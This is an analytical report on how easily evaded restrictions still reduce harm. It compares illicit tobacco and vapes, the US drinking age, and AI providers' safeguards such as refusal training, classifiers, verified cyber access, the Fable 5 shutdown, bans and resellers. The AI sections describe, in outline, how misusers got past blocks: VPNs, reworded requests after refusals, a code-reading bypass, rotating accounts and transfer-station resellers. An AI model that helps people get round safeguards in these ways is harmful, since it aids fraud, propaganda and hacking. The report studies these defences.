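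The timing also points to tax as the cause of the rise in illegal cigarettes. *National Wastewater Surveillance of Illicit Tobacco and Vaping Use Trends in Australia* tested sewage for anabasine, a chemical that distinguishes tobacco from other nicotine products, and compared the result with legal sales. The University of Queensland's *Wastewater samples reveal soaring illicit tobacco trends* (2026) reports that illegal tobacco rose from about 1,350 tonnes a year to 3,400. The sampling ended in April 2023, over a year before the pharmacy rule.

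Tax and the sales rule may still reinforce each other. In AIHW's *Daily smoking rates have fallen over the past 20 years* (2026), 57% of people who bought branded illegal tobacco said they got it from a tobacconist. A shop that already sells smuggled cigarettes can easily add vapes. Cancer campaigners blame lax control of such shops more than tax. Generation Vape's *Illicit tobacco use by Australian young adults in 2026* (2026) argues that weak laws on sale and supply contributed to the illegal market. A minister in the state of Victoria introducing powers to close rogue shops called it "undeniable" that the tax was also a factor.

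### When illegal sellers take over

An illegal market needs many customers whom the legal one no longer satisfies. Australia's pharmacy rule left many such customers because it removed the flavours and disposables that young vapers liked. Illegal sellers can also replace legal ones more easily when the product is cheap to make. Australian authorities seized 2,244 tonnes of illegal tobacco in 2024–25, roughly a third of the illegal supply bound for smokers, yet illegal sellers still supplied at least half the tobacco market. They could afford the losses because a cigarette costs very little to make compared with its street price.

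Vapes are small, which makes them easier to hide at the border, and an inspector can't tell by looking whether one labelled nicotine-free contains nicotine. The 2024 law banned imports outside the pharmacy trade of vapes with or without nicotine, so importers could no longer use that label as an excuse. Officials seized 7.5 million vape products in 2024–25, about 14 times the number of vapes imported legally.

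Once illegal tobacco and vapes are in the country, weak enforcement gives sellers less reason to hide them. Fines came to A$27.6 million that year, about 0.4% of the illegal market's estimated value of A$7.2 billion. Authorities laid 98 charges, and the penalties are lower than for other smuggled drugs. Many sellers therefore trade from ordinary high-street shops, where a teenager may find it easier to buy a vape than in a legal shop that checks ages.

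## The drinking age of 21

A restriction can reduce harm even when it is easy to evade, and the minimum legal drinking age (MLDA) of 21 is an example. Most Americans under 21 know someone old enough to buy alcohol for them, yet the evidence that the MLDA reduces harm is arguably stronger than the evidence for any of the age limits on tobacco.

The evidence is good because many states lowered their drinking age and later raised it. When Prohibition ended in 1933, 32 states set the age at 21 (Miron and Tetelbaum, *Does the Minimum Legal Drinking Age Save Lives*). Between 1970 and 1975, around the time 18-year-olds gained the vote, 29 states lowered it to 18, 19 or 20 (Toomey, Rosenfeld and Wagenaar, *The Minimum Legal Drinking Age*, 1996). Researchers soon reported more crashes among teenagers, and 16 states raised the age again between 1976 and early 1983. In 1984 Congress threatened to withhold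 highway money from any state with an age below 21. South Dakota sued and lost, while Texas and Kansas set the age at 21 through laws that would lapse if the federal penalty ended. Wyoming was the last state to comply, in July 1988.

One reason for a national rule was that young people were driving to states with a lower drinking age, drinking there and driving home. Miron and Tetelbaum cite a study by Lovenheim and Slemrod, which found that a gap in drinking ages between nearby places increased traffic deaths. The displaced drinking was more dangerous than drinking at home. Setting the same age in every state removed the reason for these trips.

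### Drinking and crashes

*Effects of Minimum Drinking Age Laws* (Wagenaar and Toomey, 2002) reviews 132 studies published between 1960 and 1999. It rates analyses as higher quality if they followed changes over time, had a comparison group, and used either a random sample or a complete count.

| Outcome | Higher-quality analyses | Significantly lower with a higher age | Significantly higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
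| Alcohol consumption | 33 | 11 | 1 |
| Traffic crashes | 79 | 46 | 0 |
| Other problems, such as vandalism and suicide | 23 | 8 | 0 |

If the drinking age made no difference, chance would produce about one significant result in each direction for consumption and about two in each direction for crashes. The actual results are far more lopsided, although many analyses cover the same states and so aren't independent. Counting results also doesn't measure the size of the effect, and an analysis of a small state that raised its age from 20 to 21 could easily miss a real benefit.

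*Environmental and Contextual Considerations* cites a review of more than 49 studies on the size of the effect. Alcohol-related crashes rose by 10% when states lowered the drinking age, and fell by an average of 16% among people under 21 when states raised it. This reversal supports the view that the drinking age caused the changes, because any other cause, such as a change in car safety or policing, would have had to reverse too.

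The effect on drinking itself was modest. O'Malley and Wagenaar (1990), in *Minimum Drinking Age Laws*, used national surveys of high school seniors. Between 1976 and 1981, 72.9% of seniors in states with a drinking age of 18 had drunk alcohol in the past month, compared with 67.0% in states with a drinking age of 21. The shares who had recently taken five or more drinks in a row were 41.3% and 36.7%, respectively.

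The researchers adjusted for religious commitment, region, parents' education and other characteristics, because states with a higher drinking age might, for example, be more religious. The gap in past-month drinking narrowed only slightly, from 5.9 percentage points to 5.6. The gap in heavy drinking shrank from 4.6 points to 2.8, a bigger change than the researchers implied. More convincingly, the difference between the two groups of states had almost disappeared by 1986, after most of the states with lower ages had raised them. Drinking also fell in states where the age had been 21 throughout, so the law explains only part of the national decline.

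### Comparing people just under and just over 21

Once every state had the same drinking age, researchers could no longer compare states, but they could compare people on either side of their 21st birthday. This method is called regression discontinuity, and it works like this:

1. Sort deaths by exact age, for example by month, and calculate the death rate at each age.
2. Fit one line to the rates below 21 and another to the rates above it. The lines capture gradual changes, such as people becoming better drivers.
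3. Extend both lines to the 21st birthday. If nothing changes on that day, they should meet. Any gap is the estimated effect of being allowed to drink.
4. Do the same with survey answers about drinking, to check that drinking jumps at the same age.

For example, if the lower line reaches 92 deaths per 100,000 people a year at age 21 and the upper line starts at 100, the effect is eight deaths, or about 9%. (These rates are invented.)

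The method assumes that nothing else that affects deaths changes abruptly at 21. *Effects of minimum legal drinking age on alcohol and marijuana use*, a study of fatally injured drivers, points out that many people leave college or start full-time work at about this age. But they do so on many different dates, so these changes are unlikely to cause a sharp jump at the birthday.

Carpenter and Dobkin (2007), in *The Effect of Alcohol Consumption on Mortality*, found these increases at age 21:

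| Outcome | Increase |
| --- | --- |
| Days on which people drink | 21% |
| Deaths from all causes | 9% |
| Deaths in motor vehicle accidents | 14% |
| Alcohol overdoses and other alcohol-related deaths | 30% |
| Suicides | 15% |

Dividing 9% by 21% gives roughly a 0.4% rise in deaths for each 1% rise in drinking days. Less serious harm is much more common. *The Minimum Legal Drinking Age and Morbidity in the United States* (2017), by the same researchers, found 8.4 more hospital admissions and 71.3 more emergency department visits per 10,000 people a year at age 21.

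A 21% rise in drinking days at 21 means that people just under the limit drink on about 17% fewer days than they would if it were legal. The other 83% of drinking days still happen, similar to the roughly 80% of affected viewing time that continued under the pornography laws. Even so, the death rate is about 8% lower just under 21 than just over it. The limit is also probably easiest to get around at this age, because someone who is nearly 21 has many friends who are already 21. But some of the rise may be due to the novelty of drinking legally, in which case the limit reduces drinking days by less than 17% in an ordinary month.

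DeSimone's *Alcohol-Induced Deaths & the Minimum Legal Drinking Age* still found a substantial jump at age 21 in deaths caused directly by alcohol, using later data from 2007 to 2015. The jump in motor vehicle deaths was not statistically significant over that whole period, though it was from 2010 onwards. The jump in suicides was smaller than in earlier data.

### Why drinking fell when alcohol was easy to get

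In tests in the early 1990s, buyers who looked under 21 and showed no ID were able to buy alcohol in at least half of their attempts. Young drinkers generally got alcohol from people over 21, including friends, parents, co-workers and strangers outside shops, so most didn't need to buy it themselves. Suppliers faced little risk of punishment. Toomey and colleagues cite an estimate that only five in every 100,000 occasions of underage drinking led to a fine or a licence penalty for a seller.

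One explanation is that getting alcohol takes more effort for people under 21. A 19-year-old who has to find someone willing to buy it and hand over the money in advance will probably skip some drinks that a 21-year-old would buy on the way home. Young drinkers also run more risk than their suppliers. For every 1,000 minors arrested for possessing alcohol, the authorities acted against only 130 sellers and 88 adults who had bought it for them.

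Making alcohol harder to get doesn't always reduce drinking, though. When Massachusetts raised its drinking age from 18 to 20, teenagers changed how they got alcohol, but researchers found no significant change in how many drank or how much, compared with New York. A group of friends who regularly drink together may need to find a source only once.

The limit may also change where young people drink. O'Malley and Wagenaar attribute the fall in fatal crashes to less drinking overall and particularly to less drinking in bars. A 22-year-old can hand a younger friend a case of beer, but can't so easily get that friend served in a bar all evening. People who drink in bars also have to get home, often by car. So young people may still get much of the alcohol from friends while drinking less in bars, the most dangerous setting. But bars weren't strict about the limit, so it can have kept only some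 young people out.

The evidence on heavy drinking is mixed. O'Malley and Wagenaar could not tell whether the drinking age affected heavy drinking among high school seniors more or less than ordinary drinking. The evidence is clearer in Canada, where the drinking age is 18 or 19 depending on the province. Carpenter, Dobkin and Warman found in *The Mechanisms of Alcohol Control* that the age limit there substantially reduces "extreme" drinking among men but not women. It also reduces deaths among young men, with much smaller effects on women, as one would expect if very heavy drinking sessions cause most of the deaths.

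A rough calculation supports the idea that the limit prevents especially dangerous drinking. Among drivers aged 16 to 20 who died in crashes in 2003, 32% had alcohol in their blood. Suppose alcohol is also involved in 32 of every 100 motor vehicle deaths just before 21. Reaching 21 adds 14 deaths per 100. If all of those involve alcohol, alcohol-related deaths rise by 44%, about twice the rise in drinking days. Even if half of the original 100 deaths involved alcohol, the rise would be 28%.

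In the harm formula, that puts *h_v*, the harm of a drinking day that still happens under the restriction, at roughly 0.84 to 0.95 times the average harm of a drinking day without it. The inputs come from different years and age groups, so the exact figures aren't reliable, but they suggest that displaced drinking is somewhat safer than the drinking it replaces.

The last explanation is that the law changed what young people considered normal. *Environmental Influences on Young Adult Drinking* (Wagenaar, Toomey and Lenk, 2004) argues that it established a norm against teenage drinking, which many people follow because they believe in obeying the law. The main reason given is that the law worked with little enforcement, but less drinking in bars would also explain that.

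Drinking after 21 gives better support for changed norms or habits. O'Malley and Wagenaar found that people who had finished school under a higher drinking age still drank less in their early twenties, when everyone their age could buy alcohol legally. Some opponents of the law had expected young people to drink more after 21 to make up for lost time.

The best-supported explanations are therefore fewer drinking days and fewer nights in bars. Norms may also matter, but they can't be the full explanation, because drinking jumps at the 21st birthday.

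### Did young people switch to cannabis?

Someone who can't get a beer may smoke cannabis instead. DiNardo and Lemieux (2001), in *Alcohol, Marijuana, and American Youth*, studied high school seniors during the 1980s and found that raising the drinking age reduced drinking but slightly increased cannabis use. Crost and Guerrero (2012), in *The Effect of Alcohol Availability on Marijuana Use*, used the age-21 comparison and found that cannabis use falls sharply at 21, just as drinking rises. Both results suggest that the drinking age leads some young people to use cannabis in place of alcohol.

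Wagenaar and Toomey disagree, citing a study by O'Malley and Wagenaar that found no compensating rise in other drug use when states raised the drinking age. They also argue that preventing teenage drinking should reduce drug use, because teenagers who drink are more likely to use drugs. The second argument is weak. The same teenagers may be drawn to both, as with vaping and smoking, so the link doesn't show what a drinker would do if alcohol became harder to get.

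Some switching to cannabis seems likely, especially among people close to 21, because Crost and Guerrero's result doesn't depend on which states changed their laws. But switching can't have cancelled the benefit of the drinking age around that age. The 9% jump at 21 is in deaths from all causes, so the comparison already counts any deaths that cannabis causes among people just under 21.

### False IDs and the people who supply alcohol

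Few teenagers relied on false ID, at least in the older surveys. Wagenaar and Toomey found that 5% to 21% had used a fake ID to get alcohol, except in one survey of sociology undergraduates, where 46% had. Teenagers have little need for a fake ID when so many shops don't ask for one.

Laws against false IDs may still help. *Examining the Intended and Unintended Impacts of Raising a Minimum Legal Drinking Age* (Roodbeen, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2021) describes a study in which stronger false-ID laws were associated with a 7.3% fall in the number of under-21 drivers who had been drinking and were involved in fatal crashes. States that tighten these laws may also be stricter about drunk driving in other ways, which may explain part of the fall.

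Underage drinking can depend on how close in age teenagers are to people who can legally buy alcohol. New Zealand lowered its purchase age from 20 to 18 in 1999. *Regulating Availability* (Gruenewald, 2011) reports that drinking then rose modestly among 18- and 19-year-olds, who could now buy alcohol, and rose more among 16- and 17-year-olds, who still could not. There were signs that older teenagers were supplying them. Campaigners who raised the tobacco age to 21 hoped for the reverse effect, with fewer older teenagers able to supply younger ones.

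Supplying alcohol to minors is an offence, but the authorities seldom punish it, so there is little evidence of what such laws could achieve. The best evidence comes from a broader programme called Communities Mobilizing for Change on Alcohol. Researchers randomly assigned 15 communities either to carry on as usual or to have organisers campaign for local policies that would make alcohol harder for young people to get. After two and a half years, fewer 18- to 20-year-olds in the campaign communities said they supplied alcohol to other underage people. Relative to the other communities, the share who tried to buy alcohol fell by 25%, the share who had drunk in the past month fell by 7%, and arrests for drunk driving fell by 23%.

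The programme tackled shops and friends together, so these figures don't isolate the effect of acting against suppliers. Enforcement can change what shops do. After three police operations with underage buyers, one area's rate of illegal sales fell from 59% to 26% within a year. But a fall in illegal sales doesn't necessarily mean that people drink less, and tobacco enforcement may have changed shops' behaviour without reducing smoking much.

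### Did the law save lives where Congress imposed it?

Miron and Tetelbaum think the benefits have been greatly exaggerated. They compared traffic deaths among 18- to 20-year-olds across states from 1976 to 2005, adjusting for income, unemployment, beer taxes, total driving, seat belt laws and each state's trend. With every state included, a drinking age of 21 reduced deaths by about 8%.

The effect came mostly from Illinois, Maryland, Michigan and New Jersey, which raised the age early. Without them, it shrank to about 3.5% and was no longer statistically significant. Among states that raised the age in 1985 or later, after the federal threat, it was under 1%.

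The late states are in one respect the better test, because they raised their drinking age under federal pressure. A state that raises it voluntarily may be cracking down on drunk driving generally, so deaths might have fallen there anyway.

Even in the early states, the benefit didn't last. Deaths fell by about 15% in the year the law changed and about 5% over the next two years, and after that there was no fall. Miron and Tetelbaum suggest that the law disrupted the networks that supplied alcohol to 18- to 20-year-olds, and that young people quickly rebuilt them, which would mean that most of the drinking stopped only temporarily.

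The estimate for deaths in the late states is too imprecise to rule out the effect found in the full sample. Judging by its standard error, it is compatible with anything from an 8% fall to a 7% rise. A drinking age of 18 also raised past-month drinking among high school seniors, by 5.0 percentage points in the early states and 2.8 points in the late ones. The late-state figure isn't statistically significant, but neither is the difference between the two.

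Some of the model's other results are hard to believe. In the late states, deaths were about 11% higher one to two years after the age went up. Rebuilt supply networks could bring deaths back to their old level, but it is unclear why they would push them above it. Higher drinking ages also went with more deaths among drivers aged 17 and under. Miron and Tetelbaum propose, for instance, that younger teenagers drink more intensely when they get fewer chances, or that police have less time to watch them. That may be so, but New Zealand's experience suggests the opposite, and the model's results may instead reflect something else that changed in those states.

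The comparison at age 21 avoids the question of why states changed their laws, because everyone in it lives under the same law. Carpenter and Dobkin (2011), in *The Minimum Legal Drinking Age and Public Health*, present it alongside evidence from states that changed their laws. According to Conversable Economist's *The Case Against Reducing the Drinking Age* (2011), both methods imply that lowering the age to 18 would cause about eight more deaths a year for every 100,000 people between 18 and 21.

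Miron and Tetelbaum object that deaths might jump at whatever age people gain access to alcohol, in which case a drinking age of 21 would only postpone deaths. Long-term studies suggest that it does more than delay them. Kaestner and Yarnoff found that men who could always drink legally when young drank 20% to 30% more as adults than men who never could, and had 10% more fatal accidents. They found no such effect for women. *The persistent effects of minimum legal drinking age laws* links lower drinking ages to more frequent binges later in life. But these studies also rely on differences between states' laws, so the objection about why states chose their laws still partly applies.

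The law probably saves lives, though fewer than officially estimated. The federal road safety agency credited it with preventing 846 traffic deaths in 1997, assuming that it reduced such deaths by 13%. If the reduction were 8%, the figure would be about 500.

### Why a leaky limit still reduced harm

Alcohol gets used up, so underage drinkers have to keep obtaining it. If an older friend buys a case of beer for one party, someone has to ask again for the next, and each time the friend may be busy or the plan may fall through. If a person needed to obtain something only once, the effort of evading the restriction would soon stop mattering.

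The danger also depends heavily on how much people drink and where. A restriction that prevents some long nights in bars, but not a few beers at a friend's house, can reduce deaths more than it reduces drinking.

A few determined drinkers cause only part of the harm. Many of the people who die are ordinary young adults who drank too much one evening, and some of them would have stayed sober if alcohol had been a little harder to get.

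Finally, most of these deaths occur in incidents that kill one or two people, so each death the age limit prevents is a gain, no matter how many drinkers evade the limit.

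## What AI providers' own restrictions block

The provider of a hosted AI model can try to stop misuse at several points. It can refuse to open an account, train the model to decline dangerous requests, screen each request with separate software, pass the request to a weaker model, review the account's activity, and close the account. These measures catch different people, and all of them also get in the way of people who mean no harm.

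### From sign-up to answer

The first barrier is account checks, which are fairly easy to get around. Anthropic blocks access to Claude from Iran, but its September 2026 misuse review describes three Iranian state-aligned propaganda operations that signed up using VPNs and foreign phone numbers. The block also keeps out ordinary Iranians, who probably have more trouble getting a foreign number than a state institution does.

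Refusal training works very well against blunt requests. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models complete requests for advanced hacking help, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 2.0% of them with its screening software switched off and 1.5% with it switched on, so training alone stopped 98% and the screening added little. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%.

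The requests OpenAI published from this test don't hide their purpose, but real misusers reword theirs. A Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and according to Anthropic the propagandist switched to citing anonymous sources. In Malaysia, Claude recognised a document as political defamation and refused a request from the operator of an election-manipulation service, who then negotiated blander wording. Both operations continued until Anthropic banned them. A refusal can still be useful, because it may remove the most dangerous part of an operation. In that case, *h_v* in the harm formula falls below 1.

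Classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers, can catch what the main model would have let through. One outside tester sent Fable 5 single-message requests for help with cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Anthropic reports that the model complied with none of the requests. The classifiers also screen for distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers. Blocking distillation could limit future substitution, since people seeking to misuse AI could switch to a good enough copy with no safeguards.

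Classifiers do well partly because Anthropic sets them to block many requests it believes are harmless. This safety margin, as Anthropic calls it, means that an attacker who slips slightly past the filter gets something innocuous. The margin affects some legitimate users much more than others. At launch, the filters intervened in under 5% of sessions on average, but they caught almost all questions about biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a new classifier, introduced two months later, cut interventions on biology questions by about 85%. So most of the biology questions the original filter caught were ones Anthropic later decided it could safely answer, such as questions about symptoms or lab results. The new filter still catches virology, toxicology and molecular design, which leaves Fable unusable for professional biology research.

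Some of those remaining cases are hard. The Florida radio station WDBO describes one in which Anthropic's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus in ways that affected how it spreads and evades immunity. The applicant could still write the proposal without AI help, and the laboratory work didn't depend on Claude.

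Rerouting a request from Fable to an older Opus model serves a student with a biology question much better than a refusal would. It also gives a misuser nothing they couldn't have got by asking Opus directly. That help may still be enough to cause harm, since criminals used Opus and smaller Claude models for every cyberattack in Anthropic's review.

Users can see this kind of rerouting and go elsewhere if they need to. Anthropic had also put hidden limits on some of Fable's capabilities. It withdrew them the day after launch, when AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage", as Goldman reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026). Hidden limits might slow displacement, because misusers who don't know about them have no reason to switch, but they may also lead legitimate users to rely on bad work.

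### Watching accounts over time

Many requests that contribute to misuse look harmless on their own. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a network of accounts that used invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to promote an influencer's criticism of the United States. The people running the accounts asked ChatGPT for code to automate social media logins, and had it remove links and extract usernames from text. A sensible filter would not block a request to tidy a list of usernames, so a provider can recognise the operation only by looking at the account as a whole.

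That requires keeping records. Anthropic requires all Fable traffic to be retained for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, and admits in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the policy has "real costs for us with customers". A hospital or law firm may have good reasons not to want its requests stored.

Monitoring can also be too slow to stop an attack. Anthropic investigated suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment not to publish it. In one break-in, the suspects went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A ban the next morning would come too late for that victim, though it would still protect later ones.

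### Verified access at OpenAI

All these layers have trouble telling defenders from attackers, because both need to find security holes. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a pilot, launched in February, that let individuals who verified their identity get fewer refusals on security work. Selected organisations could ask for more permissive models. OpenAI planned from the outset for people to switch to other models. It expected many capable models, including open-weight ones, to be widely available soon, and wanted defenders to benefit first.

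OpenAI expanded the scheme quickly. By April it was promising access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, with a special model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, for the most thoroughly vetted (*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). At the time, Anthropic was giving only about 40 organisations access to its comparable model, Claude Mythos Preview. An OpenAI researcher told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers," according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*.

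OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows what each level of access allowed, using a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write code that exploited the flaw. For a verified user, the same model wrote the code and tried it on a practice server, but refused to run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool to run it against a live website. Nothing in the request showed who owned the website, so at the highest level OpenAI relies on choosing the right users and being able to catch them if they break the rules.

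In August OpenAI reorganised the scheme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. By late November, OpenAI listed these terms:

| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | No application needed | Ordinary safeguards on every general model |
| Daybreak Blue | Verified adults, companies and governments | Fewer refusals on older models and on GPT-6 Sol and Luna, but generally not on GPT-6 Astra or later models |
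| Daybreak Red | Organisations only, with rare exceptions | Fewer refusals on the newest general models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and access to GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| Daybreak Red with separate approval | Selected Red organisations | GPT-6 Cyber |

The scheme has therefore opened to more people, while its highest level of access has become harder to get. An independent researcher can pass every check and still get only the ordinary version of OpenAI's best model. Blue removes the screening software but not the refusal training, which is why it raised the completion rate in OpenAI's test only from 1.5% to 2.0%. However, the test covered advanced attacks, and Blue is meant for work such as analysing malware and checking patches.

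OpenAI has tried to stop people without approval from using its restricted models through approved users' accounts. Approved users may not resell access or submit other people's requests. Individuals must sign in with a physical security key, which makes a stolen password much less useful. Customers without approval can hire an approved security firm. Under the arrangement in OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), firms such as IBM and CrowdStrike use the restricted models on a customer's behalf without giving the customer direct access.

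The burden falls on honest applicants. According to OpenAI's help pages, the scheme is unavailable in some regions, support staff can't overrule or explain a failed identity check, and approved users may still have defensive requests blocked. OpenAI also found a technical fault in its verification process and withdrew access from the affected Blue users, who had to apply again with no guarantee of success. The company apologised but didn't say whether the fault had let in people who should have failed.

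Tobacco inspectors test shops with decoy buyers, though the method is imperfect. In its announcements, OpenAI reports no similar test of whether a criminal with a real passport and a plausible job could get approval, and it does not say how many verified users it has caught misusing the models.

There is a little evidence that attackers find the most restricted models hard to reach. A Russian-speaking criminal whom Anthropic tracked attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to get access to an unreleased Claude model. The attacker tried more than a dozen ways to reach the model, and Anthropic says they all failed. The attacker probably went to this trouble because they thought the model was better than those already available.

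### The Fable 5 shutdown

Verified access blocks everyone by default and admits people who pass a check. In June 2026 the US government instead ordered Anthropic to exclude one group from Fable 5, a model that was already open to everyone.

Anthropic had launched Fable on 9 June. Its staff, outside firms and the US and British governments had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, although Anthropic acknowledged that Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test.

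On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that day. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

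The order came after Amazon's researchers found the bypass. In its statement that evening, Anthropic said the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It described the technique as little more than asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. It said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. It argued that if every company had to recall a product over a bypass like this, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The statement left out that Fable had written exploit code in one case, which sounds more serious than fixing a flaw.

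The letter apparently contained little of the government's reasoning. Officials believed that someone had got past Fable's safeguards, and cited national security. That might understandably alarm them, because Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and only the safeguards keep the public from using hacking skills that Anthropic rates above those of all but the best human experts. A gap that exposes something trivial at first could expose something worse a few days later.

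Anthropic replies that the bypass reached only into the safety margin. Its comparison with other models supports that but can't rule out that a worse bypass was close. The best evidence against the order comes from government researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Anthropic, they examined the safeguards from before and after the shutdown and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", which would mean the original version was hardly an emergency.

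Approved US organisations regained access to Mythos on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, and users regained access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The law firm Steptoe notes that, as conditions of the return, Anthropic promised to search its own systems for weaknesses, work with officials on later releases and tell them about misuse.

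### Why a rule for some users became a ban for all

Anthropic had no way to check users' nationality as a shop can check a customer's age by asking for ID in person, and it says it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. Pornhub was in a similar position when some states required age checks, and it blocked nearly all of those states outright.

Even passport checks at sign-up wouldn't have been enough, because many people use Claude through software that their employer or another company has built on the API. Anthropic may know which company is sending a request but not which employee typed it. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to work out for themselves which foreign staff could access the models, including through automated tools that people don't think of as Claude.

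The order also covered only one supplier. GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could both find the flaws in the Amazon report, and both remained available, so coverage (*c*) was tiny for that kind of work and an attacker could have switched models the same evening. For a little under three weeks, the order did block access to any more powerful skills that an undiscovered jailbreak might have exposed, but it also took the model away from everyone, including defenders.

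Restrictions based on identity are much easier to apply when users are checked before they get access. Mythos could return early because its users were a few organisations that Anthropic already knew. But such a scheme excludes, by default, every legitimate user who hasn't applied or can't apply.

### What providers ban, and who comes back

OpenAI and Anthropic publish selected cases of misuse rather than complete counts. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers the largest set, 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used Claude to develop malware. Only 6.5% had used it to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network, the behaviour that most clearly marked a user as dangerous.

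The share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They think attackers are getting more out of AI, but acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Better safeguards could also produce this pattern by discouraging casual misusers, so that most of those left to ban are serious ones. The 832 accounts include only those with enough detail to analyse, so the figures can't show whether total misuse rose or fell.

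A banned user can open another account. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts while producing at least 1,500 fake headlines and 300 invented stories in support of a political party. Anthropic expects whoever was behind it to try again, and has built detectors for the operation's behavior rather than its account names. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a propaganda operation, probably from Russia, that returned to ChatGPT after an earlier disruption and used it to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video generators.

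That operation was combining services, which is common. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that people who misuse AI may use different models at different stages of their work. This makes bans less effective, because a user who already has accounts elsewhere can switch with almost no effort. It also makes displacement harder to detect, because activity on a second service may have begun long before the first one banned anyone.

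Of the cases in these reports, one from Kenya comes closest to showing a banned user using another service. OpenAI noticed someone it had banned returning to its platform, and tipped off Anthropic. Anthropic then looked for similar activity and found an account using Claude to write political tweets in batches of 50, disguised as the views of ordinary Kenyans. Anthropic doesn't say when this person started using Claude, so it is unclear whether the OpenAI ban prompted the move. The tweets seem to have reached no real audience.

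Without the tip, OpenAI would have recorded only a banned account, and anyone counting bans would have treated the case as prevented misuse. Anthropic says it cannot directly observe a propaganda operation after the material is published and has to rely on other companies and public sources to learn what happened next.

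## Resellers, stolen accounts and shared jailbreaks

A banned user doesn't need a new account if somebody else will pass on their requests. Underage smokers often get cigarettes through friends, who each supply a few people and earn little from it. Most people who pass on access to AI models are running businesses. One business can serve thousands of customers, but it has to advertise, take payments and keep servers running, and a provider or a court can shut down these operations.

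### Resellers who get round regional bans

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and OpenAI forbids direct access from there. Many Chinese developers instead use "transfer stations", servers abroad that forward a customer's request to the American provider through one of the station's own accounts and pass back the answer. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes customers ranging from students and professors to companies. They pay in yuan through WeChat or Alipay, often at about a tenth of Anthropic's price.

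Customers excluded by the restrictions pay resellers less than permitted customers pay, although restrictions usually make a product more expensive for the people they exclude. Part of the discount comes from splitting flat-rate subscriptions among many users, and some accounts cost the reseller almost nothing because they were opened with stolen cards. Some resellers secretly substitute a cheaper model for the one the customer paid for. The largest part of the discount may come from keeping customers' conversations and selling them as training data, though in May Qian's only evidence for this was what developers had said. By September Anthropic had found that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, was using transcripts bought from data vendors. It had also found that another Chinese company, MiniMax, ran its own reseller through a shell company, apparently to collect conversations.

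Customers of unofficial resellers often don't get what they pay for. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 of these resellers from the code behind 187 research papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of them, and four of the 17 have since closed. The researchers tested three closely. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of questions on a medical exam correctly through Google's own service, but about 37% through the resellers. Eleven of the 24 model connections they checked failed a test that identifies a model from the way it answers.

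Newer models have the same problem. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, bought access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 from 20 resellers. Seven of the ten that charged less than the official price gave measurably different answers from the official model, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. That gap could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and altered settings can change answers even when the model is genuine. For identical requests, five resellers also reported thousands more tokens (the chunks of text that customers pay for) than the official service did.

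Someone who pays a reseller for a restricted model may therefore be using one that anybody can download. Such a buyer believes they have bypassed the restriction, but they have substituted an open model for the restricted one. People can also use a restricted model while believing it is an open one. Anthropic found that Moonshot, which makes the open-weight Kimi models, had silently forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days. One customer, probably affiliated with China's military, asked what they thought was Kimi to judge whether a person under camera surveillance was behaving abnormally. In both cases, people asked which model they had switched to would give the wrong answer.

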